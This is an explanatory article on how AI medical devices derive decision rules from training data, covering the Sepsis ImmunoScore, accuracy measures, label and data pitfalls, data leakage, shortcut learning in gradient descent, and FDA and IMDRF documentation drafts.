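# How AI medical devices learn decision rules from training data, and why unfamiliar inputs make their outputs hard to predict

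## What an AI medical device is and how its software differs from written rules

An AI medical device is a medical device, or a program that itself counts as one, whose function depends on a model fitted to data. The model is a mathematical function that takes in a scan, a heart tracing or a set of laboratory results and returns a number, such as the estimated chance that the patient has a given disease. In ordinary medical software, a programmer writes the steps that lead from the measurements to the result, whereas in an AI device a fitting procedure derives them from the records of past patients. Clinics then use the fitted rule with patients, scanners and hospitals that those records may not have covered, and its output in such cases is often hard to predict.

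The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, distinguishes the model from the device in its 2026 draft for manufacturers, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*. The model is only the function that produces predictions, while the device is the whole product around it, including the connection to hospital records and whatever the clinician reads on the screen. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent disease, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *How FDA Regulates Artificial Intelligence in Medical Products*. Software intended to find wrist fractures in X-rays is therefore a device, but a program that schedules the X-rays is not, because Congress exempted administrative software in 2016.

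The FDA publishes a list of the AI devices it has authorised. After the update of 4 September 2026, the list had 1,614 entries, the latest authorised on 29 June, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports the same total, with 1,230 devices (76%) in radiology, 154 in cardiovascular medicine and 76 in neurology. The FDA authorised only 42 of the listed devices in the two decades to 2015, compared with 335 in 2025 alone.

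*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) gives a lower total, counted up to 5 December 2025. New authorisations account for most of the gap between 1,357 and 1,614, but the FDA also adds older decisions retroactively. The September 2026 version of its list includes 1,433 decisions dated before the end of 2025. Even 1,614 is a minimum, because the list is not comprehensive and staff find entries mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, according to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. Hospitals also use predictive software that the FDA never reviewed, as MedTech Dive noted of sepsis tools when the agency authorised its first one in 2024.

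### Two rules for the same task

Sepsis, a severe and often fatal reaction to infection, illustrates the difference between the two kinds of software because people have both written rules and fitted models to detect it. A very simple written rule might alert the nurse if the patient's temperature exceeds 38.5 °C. Anyone can read this rule and work out what it does for any patient. Some patients with sepsis are abnormally cold, and a doctor can see without running the software that the rule will miss them. Real systems have many more conditions, such as limits on blood pressure and breathing rate, but a person wrote each one, usually based on a clinical guideline or the medical literature.

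In 2024 the FDA authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by the Chicago company Prenosis. Temperature is one of its 22 inputs. Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, a consultancy's page that reproduces the FDA's review summary, describes the model as a random forest of 1,000 decision trees. A decision tree is a branching series of questions, each of which compares one input with a cut-off, such as whether the temperature is above a certain value or the creatinine is below one. A fitting procedure chose the questions and cut-offs, using data from 2,366 patients at three sites. People chose the 22 inputs and the type of model, and three physicians reviewed charts to help settle which of the training patients had sepsis. But nobody decided how a temperature of 39 °C should affect the result. Its effect depends on the path that the patient's other values take through each tree.

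An engineer with full access to the forest could print all 1,000 trees and still have no usable summary of them. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML) in Medical Devices* (2020), a briefing for a patient advisory committee, quotes the legal scholar W. Nicholson Price on two kinds of opaque rules. Some are explicit but too complex for people to understand. For others, even the programmers don't know exactly which factors decide the result.

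### One case from record to screen

The FDA's summary of the ImmunoScore includes a sample output for a 56-year-old, which makes it possible to follow a case through the device.

When a clinician orders the score for a patient with suspected infection, the software collects 22 inputs from the hospital record: age, vital signs, blood counts, blood chemistry and three markers associated with sepsis. Twelve of these inputs are compulsory. If any of the twelve is still missing after three and a half hours, the screen shows "No Result" instead of a score.

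The software next preprocesses the hospital record, turning it into the fixed list of numbers that the model requires. Where there are several measurements of the same thing, the software has to select one. In the sample case, the selected platelet count dates from 11:48, the sodium from 15:04, and the temperature from 22:47. Albumin, one of the ten optional inputs, is missing. The device uses additional small models, also fitted to the training data, to estimate such missing values from those present, so some of the main model's inputs may be estimates.

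Each tree in the forest then returns a probability of sepsis. The software averages the thousand probabilities and rescales the average using a fitted curve. The sample patient's score is 92 on a scale from 0 to 100.

A score becomes a finding only after someone sets thresholds. IMDRF gives the example of a thermometer, which can use the same underlying model to report a temperature in degrees, a category such as "normal" or "fever", or just a positive or negative. The ImmunoScore has three thresholds, at 12.2, 30.6 and 87.2, which divide patients into low, medium, high and very high risk. Prenosis derived them from the training data. It set the lowest threshold to catch most cases of sepsis, and accepted that half of the patients without sepsis would also score above it. The sample patient's score of 92 falls in the very high risk category.

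The clinician sees the score, its category, a list of the inputs that raised the score and a list of those that lowered it. The first list includes a temperature of 39.92 °C, which would also have triggered an alert under the simple written rule. The second includes a white blood cell count of 11.5, which many laboratories would flag as slightly high. Infection often raises that count, but in combination with this patient's other inputs, it lowered the score. According to the FDA summary, the relationship between inputs and estimate "may be complex". The FDA does not allow the score to be the sole basis for a diagnosis, so the clinician must decide what to do next.

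### Measuring how good the scores are

Most of the evidence about AI devices is reported in five measures, which can all be defined from one table. Suppose a model sorts 1,000 emergency patients into three groups by their predicted risk of sepsis, and 100 of the patients have sepsis (these figures are invented). To count those 100, someone has to decide which diagnosis or outcome will be treated as the right answer, which is called the reference standard.

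| Predicted risk | Patients with sepsis | Patients without sepsis | All patients | Share with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60 | 90 | 150 | 40% |
| 10% | 30 | 270 | 300 | 10% |
| 2% | 10 | 540 | 550 | 1.8% |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

Suppose the device raises an alert only for the top group. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease who trigger an alert, here 60 of 100, or 60%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease who trigger no alert, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct, here 60 of 150, or 40%. If the hospital lowers the threshold so that the middle group also triggers alerts, the same model's sensitivity rises to 90%, while its specificity drops to 60% and its PPV to 20%. A sensitivity figure is therefore of little use without the threshold and specificity.

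PPV also depends on how common the disease is. If ten patients had sepsis instead of a hundred, with the original threshold, sensitivity and specificity, 6 of the 96 alerts would be correct, a PPV of about 6%.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does without a threshold. It measures discrimination, that is, how well the scores rank ill patients above healthy ones. Pair each of the 100 patients with sepsis with each of the 900 without, which makes 90,000 pairs. In 64,800 of them the septic patient is in the higher group. In 18,900 both patients are in the same group, and such ties count half. The AUROC is then

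(64,800 + 9,450) / 90,000 = 0.825,

where 0.5 is what coin-tossing would achieve and 1 is a perfect ranking. The ImmunoScore is in the same region. In a validation study of 746 patients from three independent hospital sites its AUROC was 0.81, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 0.86, when the majority view of three physicians was the reference standard. With a unanimous standard it was 0.84.

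Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match the actual rates of sepsis. In the table they match, or nearly so. For example, 40% of the patients with a predicted risk of 40% had sepsis. If the model had instead given the same three groups risks of 80%, 20% and 4%, the ranking of patients would not change and the AUROC would still be 0.825, but a doctor who took the figures literally would overestimate everyone's risk by a factor of two. A device can therefore discriminate well but be badly calibrated. Some makers do not present their scores as probabilities. The FDA warns users of the ImmunoScore that a score of 20 does not mean a 20% chance of sepsis.

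### Locked models and the meanings of "unpredictable"

After fitting, the maker can freeze the model's parameters, the numbers that fitting adjusted. The FDA's 2020 briefing describes the resulting locked model as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input. A continuously learning, or adaptive, model keeps adjusting its parameters to new patients after sale. Up to October 2020 the FDA had authorised only locked models, and the ImmunoScore is also locked. A maker can still replace one locked version with another, and IMDRF treats these occasional updates separately from models that update themselves.

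Neither a locked nor an adaptive model is clearly safer. The Pew Charitable Trusts point out that a locked model can lose accuracy when treatments or populations change. An adaptive model might keep up, but it might also learn biased practices from the hospital that uses it, or get worse for a small group of patients while improving on average. It is also harder to test, because the model in use is no longer the one the regulator examined.

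People call both kinds unpredictable, and they do not always mean the same thing.

They may mean that one and the same input can give different outputs. An adaptive model can do this, if it has changed between one use and the next. So can a device built on a generative model, the kind that composes text, where software commonly picks the words partly at random. The FDA asked for public comment on generative devices in August 2026, and Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's digest of the proposal, mentions the monitoring of "non-deterministic systems" as a particular challenge. A locked classifier, meaning a locked model that sorts patients into categories, normally has no such variation. The ImmunoScore does use random sampling in one place, to estimate how much each input contributed to the score, but it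 starts the sampling from a fixed seed, so that the sequence of random numbers is the same on each run. (Two blood pressure readings from one patient, a minute apart, are two different inputs.)

Or they may mean that a small change in the input can produce a large change in the output. This happens with both locked classifiers and written rules. The simple sepsis rule gives no alert at 38.5 °C but gives one at 38.6 °C, and an ImmunoScore of 87.1 is "high" while one of 87.3 is "very high". The written rule has a single, known cut-off, whereas every tree in a forest has its own cut-offs. Crossing one cut-off in one tree changes the forest's average by at most a thousandth, but a change in the input that crosses cut-offs in several hundred trees at once can change the average a lot. No document lists where that happens, so developers have to look for it by experiment. Under the FDA's (2024)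 order authorising the ImmunoScore, makers of all devices of this type must test how the outputs respond when they perturb the inputs or leave some out.

The last meaning of "unpredictable" is that nobody can foresee what the rule will return for an input unlike those it was derived from. This also applies to locked classifiers, and it has nothing to do with chance. Prenosis fitted the ImmunoScore to adults only, and the FDA notes that nobody had evaluated it in patients under 18. Suppose someone ran the forest on a two-year-old's values. A resting pulse of 120 is ordinary at that age and worrying in an adult, but each tree would sort the child by cut-offs derived from adults. The forest would return the same score every time, but nobody could know that score without doing the computation, or have grounds to trust it afterwards. The written rule gives an alert above 38.5 °C at any age, so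 its output for a toddler is known in advance, and a paediatrician can judge at once whether it is sensible.

Age is easy to state on a label. The FDA's order requires makers of sepsis devices to tell users in which situations performance may fall short, and the ImmunoScore's stated limits include intensive care and labour wards, where Prenosis had not validated it. Changes such as a new laboratory blood analyser, or doctors ordering cultures for different patients, are much harder to list in advance, so the order also requires makers to keep measuring performance once the device is on the market and to look for the cause of any change.

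## How clinical records become training examples

All the cut-offs in the Sepsis ImmunoScore's trees come from the records of 2,366 patients. Before fitting, people had to turn each record into a training example, which pairs a fixed list of inputs with a label, the answer the model should return. For a sepsis model, the inputs are vital signs and blood values, and the label is "sepsis" or "no sepsis". For an X-ray model, the input is a grid of brightness values. The fitting procedure uses only these examples, so the model cannot learn from facts about the patient that they leave out.

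### Which patients and images get in

A hospital has records only of the people who came to it, and a test result exists only if someone ordered the test. Routine records also reflect what patients could afford and what they preferred, as IMDRF points out, so they may be a poor guide to care elsewhere. Each training example must also have a reliable diagnosis, which narrows the group further. Doctors usually biopsy a mole because it looks suspicious, so a collection of moles with biopsy results contains few that looked harmless. A model fitted to that collection has almost no examples of the ordinary moles that make up most of what people photograph at home.

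Developers then exclude cases in which the image is blurred, the record has too many gaps, or the patient moved to another hospital before anyone settled the diagnosis. Each exclusion is reasonable because the example lacks a usable input or answer, but the excluded patients are not a random sample. Very ill people find it hard to stand up or hold their breath for an X-ray, so a rule about image quality removes a larger share of them than of other patients. Unless the maker adds a separate check that rejects poor images, the finished device will still score such images, even though it was trained on none of them.

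The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, is stricter about test data than about training data. Device makers may clean the training data by removing incorrect, duplicate or incomplete records, but they should process the test data only in ways that match what the device will encounter in use. Otherwise, the published accuracy applies to patients with cleaner records than those seen in clinics. IMDRF adds that anomalies found during cleaning will probably recur once the device is on sale, so makers should plan for them.

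Some patients are missing from the training data because their condition is rare. If the data include only a few people with an unusual form of a disease, the FDA draft suggests telling users, who may want to know this when the device proposes that diagnosis.

### Settling the right answer

For some tasks, the reference standard can come from a biopsy or the patient's later death, but for many others it is the opinion of doctors, who disagree with each other.

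Suppose that three doctors read each scan and that each is right 85% of the time (an invented figure). If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 0.94.

About 6% of the labels are then wrong, even after three readings. The developer could instead keep only the scans on which all three doctors agree. Nearly all of those labels would be right, but the doctors would agree on only 62% of the scans, and the other 38%, probably the hardest, would have no label. Doctors with similar training also tend to misread the same scans, so their errors are not independent and a majority vote helps less than the formula implies. It helps least if the doctors confer, which is one reason the FDA recommends that each annotator work without knowing the others' decisions.

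The ImmunoScore's AUROC was slightly higher against the unanimous standard than against the majority view. The difference may be partly chance, since the higher figure is within the confidence interval of the lower one, but it would also be expected if doctors agree more often on easy cases.

A majority vote also discards information about how much the doctors disagreed. A patient whom two of three doctors considered septic gets the same label as one whom all three considered septic. Unless the developer records the split, the model is trained as if both cases were equally certain.

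Paying three doctors to read 100,000 X-rays is expensive, so developers often use the reports that radiologists wrote when the X-rays were first read. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025) notes that these reports often serve as a proxy for the truth despite their limitations. A radiologist writes a report to answer another doctor's question and may not mention a finding that everyone already knows about. A program then has to extract the label from the text without mistaking "no sign of a collapsed lung" for a collapsed lung. Some of the 16 radiologists interviewed for the paper doubted whether such programs were accurate enough for checking AI devices in use.

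Even a fairly accurate program can produce poor labels if the condition is uncommon. If 100 of 1,000 X-rays show a collapsed lung, and the program finds 90 of them but also wrongly marks 45 of the other 900 (again, invented figures), a third of its 135 positive labels are wrong. A perfect model tested against these labels would flag the 100 real cases, but only 90 of those are among the 135, so its measured sensitivity would be 67%. Its measured specificity would still be 99%.

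If such errors are random, they mostly make the learned rule less precise and make good models look worse than they are. Systematic errors are more serious. If radiologists regularly write "unchanged" for patients whose collapsed lung they saw the day before, and the program labels those reports negative, the model is trained to treat a recognisable kind of ill patient as healthy. Because the same program produces the test labels, this mistake is scored as correct in testing.

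### A label that measures something else

Sometimes the records lack the information that matters, so developers use a recorded substitute. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines such a case. US health systems use commercial software to select patients with complex needs for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. Developers fit this software the same way as a diagnostic model, although it does not diagnose anything. The product in the study used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict the patient's total medical costs in the following year. Health systems used the prediction as a measure of need.

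The researchers had scores, costs and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital. The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

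Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The article suggests several possible reasons, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. Whatever the reasons, a model that predicted cost correctly would understate how ill Black patients were. Comparing its predictions with actual costs could not have revealed this, however many patients were included, because the cost predictions were right.

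To find out how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues fitted new models to the hospital's data, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The chronic-conditions model was a little worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

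The article's abstract gives a larger figure, an increase from 17.7% to 46.5% in the share of Black patients who would receive extra help. This figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients, based on the conditions they had in the year being predicted. That information isn't available when a model makes its prediction, so the retrained models are better evidence of what changing the label can achieve.

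Doctors made the final decision about who joined the programme, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose patients at random among those with similar scores. Cost was an ordinary choice of label. The Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used products of this kind by how accurately they predicted cost.

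### Turning records into numbers

A model needs all its inputs in one format, whereas hospital images and records come in many. The conversion always discards something.

If an X-ray is 40 cm wide and 2,000 pixels across, each pixel covers 0.2 mm. A developer might shrink it to 250 pixels across to reduce the computation needed for training. Each new pixel then covers 1.6 mm and is the average of 64 original ones. A hairline fracture one original pixel wide fills at most about 8 of those 64, so it keeps at most about an eighth of its contrast. But the radiologist who labeled the image "fracture" looked at it in full size, so some training examples may have a label that nothing visible in the shrunken image supports.

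Developers also normalise images, which means putting the brightness values on a common scale. In CT scans the values have a fixed meaning, with air at about −1,000, water at 0 and dense bone at 1,000 or more. A developer working on lungs might cap the values at 400, which makes dense bone and a metal clip look the same. Ordinary X-rays have no fixed scale, so developers commonly adjust each image to the same average brightness and contrast. This removes differences between machines, but it can also weaken a real sign of disease, such as the general whiteness of lungs full of fluid.

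The main problem with clinical records is missing values. The ImmunoScore replaces a missing albumin value with an estimate typical of similar patients in the training data, so if the patient's albumin is unusually low, the model receives a normal-looking number instead. Filling the gap also hides that nobody ordered the test, which can be informative because doctors order more tests when they are worried. A developer can add a yes-or-no input for whether the test was ordered, but the decision rule then depends partly on the test-ordering habits of the training hospitals.

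Even a complete record can mislead if two systems use the same field name for different things. The FDA's example is a field called "sex", which may contain sex at birth in the device maker's data and self-reported sex in the hospital's.

When developers have too few examples, they can make more by slightly rotating real images or changing their brightness, which is called augmentation, or by generating synthetic patients by computer. Augmentation assumes that the change does not affect the diagnosis. A small rotation is usually harmless, but a mirror image of a chest puts the heart on the wrong side. Synthetic data can help with rare diseases, but IMDRF warns that they may lack the complexity of real cases and questions whether they can adequately replace human data in validation studies.

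### Splitting the data, and how leakage inflates results

Developers normally divide the finished examples into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the model's parameters, the tuning set to compare versions of the model, and the test set to measure the performance of the version they choose. Many developers call the tuning set the "validation set", but regulators use "validation" for evidence that the finished device meets the requirements of its intended use. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the FDA therefore asks device makers not to use "validation" for training or tuning.

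A test result is only informative if the test examples are new to the model. Leakage is any route by which information about them gets into the development of the model. The simplest route is through patients who have several images. Imagine that every patient has four chest X-rays, and that the developer shuffles all the images and puts 70% in the training set, 10% in the tuning set and 20% in the test set. For any test image, the chance that at least one of the same patient's other three images is in the training set is

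1 − 0.3³ = 0.973.

Almost every test patient is then also a training patient. X-rays of one person share the shape of the ribs, old scars and perhaps a pacemaker, and they often have the same label. A flexible model can fit these personal details and return the label that went with them, without detecting any disease. If it is right for 80% of new patients but for 95% of patients it was fitted to, the test will report

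0.973 × 95% + 0.027 × 80% = 94.6%.

The figures of 80% and 95% are invented, and the real gap depends on the model and the data. Splitting the data by patient fixes the problem, because all images of one person then go into the same set.

Even when developers split the data by patient, test results can overstate a device's accuracy. When developers combine databases, a person with two identification numbers may end up in both the training and test sets, which is one reason to search for duplicates. Developers may also have used all the data, before splitting them, to calculate the average brightness or fit the small models that fill in missing values. An input may have been recorded after the diagnosis, such as an antibiotic that a doctor prescribed because the patient had sepsis. Or the team may repeatedly change the device in response to test results and retest it on the same patients,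 which gradually tunes it to the test set.

The FDA draft addresses this last problem by recommending that makers keep test data away from the developers and state which version of the model they tested. It also recommends that test data generally come from different sites than the training data. This makes overlap between patients unlikely and can help the maker notice if the model relies on some peculiarity of the original hospitals. A random split of one hospital's patients can't reveal that, because the peculiarity would be in both the training data and the test data.

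### What is known about the training data of authorised devices

For most authorised devices, the public cannot find out who the training patients were. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* cites a review of 692 devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2023. Only 3.6% of the public summaries gave patients' race or ethnicity, and 0.9% of the devices had any information on their social and economic circumstances. The share of summaries that included race or ethnicity rose to 15.5% among the 168 devices authorised in 2024, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

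*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that the public summaries for 95.5% of devices did not report the demographics of the test patients. The few devices with reported demographics had been tested on too few patients from racial or ethnic minorities. The article acknowledges that makers may have given the FDA information that the summaries omit, so the percentage measures what outsiders can check. A device with no published demographics may have been trained on data from a very mixed group of patients or a very narrow one.

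Academic papers are somewhat more open, at least in the United States. *Gender and racial bias unveiled*, a review of 390 studies of clinical models, found that about 84% did not report ethnic composition, compared with 44% of the US studies. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* found that 35.8% of AI studies in leading eye journals from 2020 to 2023 reported race, ethnicity or ancestry.

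The limited evidence on geography also comes mainly from research. Chow and colleagues cite a review in which most US patient groups used to train deep learning algorithms came from California, Massachusetts and New York. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* describes a search that found 94 open-access datasets, with about 508,000 images from 122,000 patients, mostly from Asia, North America and Europe. Another review covered 110 collections of MRI scans, none of which came from a low- or middle-income country. Makers of commercial devices may have private data from elsewhere. Nearly 58% of the devices authorised in 2024 came from companies outside the United States, which suggests that foreign data are common, though a company's address doesn't establish where the patients in its data lived.

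### What regulators ask makers to document

The FDA and IMDRF both ask for a written history of the data in their drafts. The FDA draft lists what to submit for review, while the IMDRF draft gives considerations for device makers in any country.

| Step | FDA draft, January 2025 | IMDRF draft, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Names of sites, dates, inclusion and exclusion criteria, size and limitations of each dataset | Criteria defined before collection or analysis; consistent processing across sources |
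| Cleaning | Processing steps and treatment of missing data | Procedures defined in advance; a record of every step |
| Reference standard | Method, uncertainty, number and qualifications of the clinicians, and how far they disagree | Data that suit the model's reference standard |
| Splitting | Use made of each subset; controls that keep test data separate | Enough data for independent training and test sets |
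| Representativeness | Patient characteristics, equipment and sites, with results for subgroups | Similar, plus a warning to users where a group remains under-represented |
| Traceability | Version control of stored data | Origin and all later changes, so that makers can trace faults to their cause |

The FDA draft suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate for clinical validation. It also recommends that the device's labelling include the sources, sites, size and demographic make-up of the development data, which would make public much of the information that is now missing.

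It is less clear how far makers have to comply. MedTech Dive reported that Michelle Tarver, the director of the FDA's device centre, said all AI algorithms are required to be trained on data that reflect the intended patients. But the FDA's draft guidance contains only recommendations, which would stay non-binding even if the agency finalised it.

The FDA guidance was not yet final in October 2026. The agency had put it on the lower-priority B-list in *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that on 1 October the agency made finishing it one of its top priorities for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. IMDRF's document is a draft dated 7 April 2026. It states that it is neither regulation nor guidance, and each country can decide how much of it to adopt.

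## How training turns examples into a decision rule

Once the examples are ready, developers choose a type of function with adjustable parameters, and a program searches for parameter values that bring the function's outputs close to the labels. For neural networks, which are common in imaging devices, the search is a loop. The program predicts an output for each example, measures the error, works out how a small change in each parameter would alter that error, shifts every parameter a little in the direction that reduces it, and starts again. (The trees in the ImmunoScore come from a different kind of search. For each branch, the program tries many questions and cut-offs and keeps the one that best separates ill from healthy patients.)

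Logistic regression is the simplest model that developers fit with this loop. It is also a good introduction to neural networks, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes as logistic regressions stacked on top of each other.

### Predict, measure, adjust

Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The weights w and the constant b, called the bias, are the parameters. Because z can be any number, the model converts it into a probability ŷ between 0 and 1:

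ŷ = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If z is 0, the probability is 0.5. If z is 2, it is 0.88, and if z is −2, it is 0.12.

The program then compares ŷ with the label y, which is 1 for an ill patient and 0 for a healthy one. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss:

L = −[y ln ŷ + (1 − y) ln(1 − ŷ)]

For an ill patient, only the first term counts. A prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6, so confident mistakes produce large losses. The goal of training is to make the average loss over all examples as small as possible.

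To find out which way to move a weight, the program computes the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. The list of all these slopes is the gradient. In logistic regression each slope has a simple form:

slope for wⱼ = average of (ŷ − y)xⱼ

The slope is the prediction error multiplied by the input, averaged over the examples. The program multiplies the slope by a step size, called the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the old weight. Steps that are too large overshoot the minimum, and very small ones take too long to reach it. With large datasets, developers usually compute each step from a batch of perhaps 512 or 1,024 examples.

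The formula uses the numerical value of each input but no information about what the input represents, so a sign of disease and a quirk of the hospital enter it in the same way.

### Eight X-rays

This invented example has eight training X-rays with two inputs each. Input x₁ is +1 if the lung shows an opacity, a pale area that may indicate disease, and −1 otherwise. Input x₂ is +1 if the X-ray comes from a portable machine and −1 if from a fixed one. Hospitals use portable machines for patients too ill to leave their beds, and in this example that pattern has no exceptions.

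| Patients | Opacity (x₁) | Machine (x₂) | Label (y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 ill | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| 1 ill | −1 | +1 | 1 |
| 1 healthy | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 healthy | −1 | −1 | 0 |

With both weights at zero, every prediction is 0.5, so the error ŷ − y is −0.5 for each ill patient and +0.5 for each healthy one. For opacity, six patients contribute −0.5 to the slope and the two exceptions contribute +0.5, which averages to −0.25. For the machine, all eight contribute −0.5. One step with a learning rate of 1 therefore gives

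w₁ = 0.25 and w₂ = 0.5.

There is no bias term, but one would have stayed at zero anyway, because the errors of the ill and healthy patients cancel out.

The three ill patients with an opacity now score 0.68, and the ill patient without one scores 0.56. The healthy patient with an opacity scores 0.44, and the other three score 0.32. At a threshold of 0.5, the rule gets all eight right. Because the machine weight is twice the opacity weight, the machine type determines which side of the threshold each score falls on, and the opacity only moves the score within that side.

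It might seem that the program just stopped too early. The next table continues the same calculation.

| Steps | Opacity weight | Machine weight | Average loss | Score of the ill patient without an opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 2.13 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.55 | 6.76 | 0.001 | 0.998 |

The loss keeps falling, but the rule relies more and more on the machine. Six patients' examples raise the opacity weight and two lower it, and it levels off at about 0.55, where these effects balance. All eight examples raise the machine weight, so it keeps growing. An ill patient with an opacity, imaged on a new hospital's fixed machine, would score 0.44 after one training step and 0.002 after a thousand.

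Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved a general version of this result in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017). If some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly, gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit, while their proportions approach those of the maximum-margin rule. This rule keeps the examples nearest the boundary as far from it as possible. In the eight-patient example it gives opacity a weight of zero, because any other value would bring two patients closer to the boundary. The proportions change very slowly. The opacity weight is 50% of the machine weight after one step, 27% after ten and 8% after a thousand. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also says that late in training the weights mostly get larger while their proportions change slowly. The result is specific to plain gradient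 descent, and Soudry and colleagues note that other ways of updating the weights, such as Adam, can lead to different proportions.

In the example, the machine type predicts the label perfectly and the opacity doesn't, but training can favour the wrong input even when the right one is perfect. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, simulated 1,000 training examples with 300 inputs. One input always matched the label. Another matched it only 90% of the time, but its values were ten times as large. The other 298 were random noise. Logistic regression classified all the training examples correctly but was right less than 40% of the time on new data in which the second input matched the label in only 10% of cases. The training loss was about a billionth, so the search had not got stuck.

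The explanation again involves the maximum margin. An input with large values needs only a small weight to have a large effect, so relying on it keeps the weights small. The rule then fits the remaining 10% of examples by memorising their noise. The proof by Puli and colleagues covers only cases where the misleading input is large enough. In an X-ray, something that alters the whole image, such as the contrast of a particular machine, might have the same advantage over a small opacity.

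Puli and colleagues also designed losses that favour equal margins for all examples, which reduced the problem in several image and text tasks. The losses would not help with the eight X-rays, because the only weights that give all eight patients equal margins are zero for opacity and some positive number for the machine. To get a better rule, the developer would need different examples, such as healthy people X-rayed on the portable machine.

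### Features learned in layers

In the eight-patient example, a person had already chosen to record opacity and machine type. A real imaging model receives only brightness values. A 250-by-250-pixel image has 62,500 of them, and no single pixel is very informative, so a weighted sum of pixels makes a poor diagnostic rule. Developers used to write programs that extracted useful features first, but a deep network computes its own features from the pixels.

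The network consists of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of numbers from the layer before and then applies a simple non-linear step, such as replacing negative results with zero. Without that step, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. A unit in the first layer might cover a patch of three by three pixels, with weights of −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and +1 in the right. On a uniform patch, its output is 0. If the left and middle columns have a brightness of 10 and the right column has 60, its output is 3 × (60 − 10) = 150. The unit detects vertical edges that are brighter on the right. Training, rather than a person, sets the nine weights, arriving at these values or others because they help to reduce the loss.

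Later layers combine the results of earlier ones, so their units can respond to curves, textures and eventually larger shapes. The FDA's 2020 briefing describes this as building more complicated concepts from simpler ones. The last layer is often a logistic regression whose inputs are the learned features. The network can make the effect of one input depend on the others, unlike logistic regression on the original inputs.

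The loop is the same as before. To get the slopes, the program works backwards through the layers from the error at the output, using the chain rule of calculus to calculate how much each parameter contributed. A single backward pass gives the slopes for all parameters. However, the loss of a deep network can have many valleys, while that of logistic regression has at most one. Developers also have to start a network from small random numbers, because units that began with identical weights would receive identical updates and stay identical. The starting numbers influence which of many possible rules the training reaches.

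Because a network has to learn its features, it may never learn one for a useful sign of disease. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates this with a network of 500 hidden units and points in a plane that belong to two classes. In one arrangement, the network used both the horizontal and the vertical position. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate the classes, it learned to use only the horizontal position. This happens because ŷ − y in the slope formula is close to zero once one feature gives the right answer for an example, and that example then contributes almost nothing to learning any other feature. In the eight-patient example, the errors for six of the patients shrink from 0.5 to 0.06 in ten steps. Opacity is supplied as an input there, but a network would have to construct it from pixels, with very little error left to learn from.

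### Holding the fit back

Neural networks have so many parameters that they can fit noise in the training data. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Miller and Blume, 2026) compares models that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack. Its logistic regression had 9 parameters and its neural network had 34,381, but both were trained on samples of only 500 or 5,000 patients. A network of that size can match the labels of all 500 patients, including any wrong labels, and still predict poorly for new patients.

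Regularisation techniques make it harder for a model to memorise individual patients. The most common one adds a penalty to the loss proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so a weight stays large only if it reduces the error by enough to offset the penalty. Another is to stop training when the loss on separate data begins to rise.

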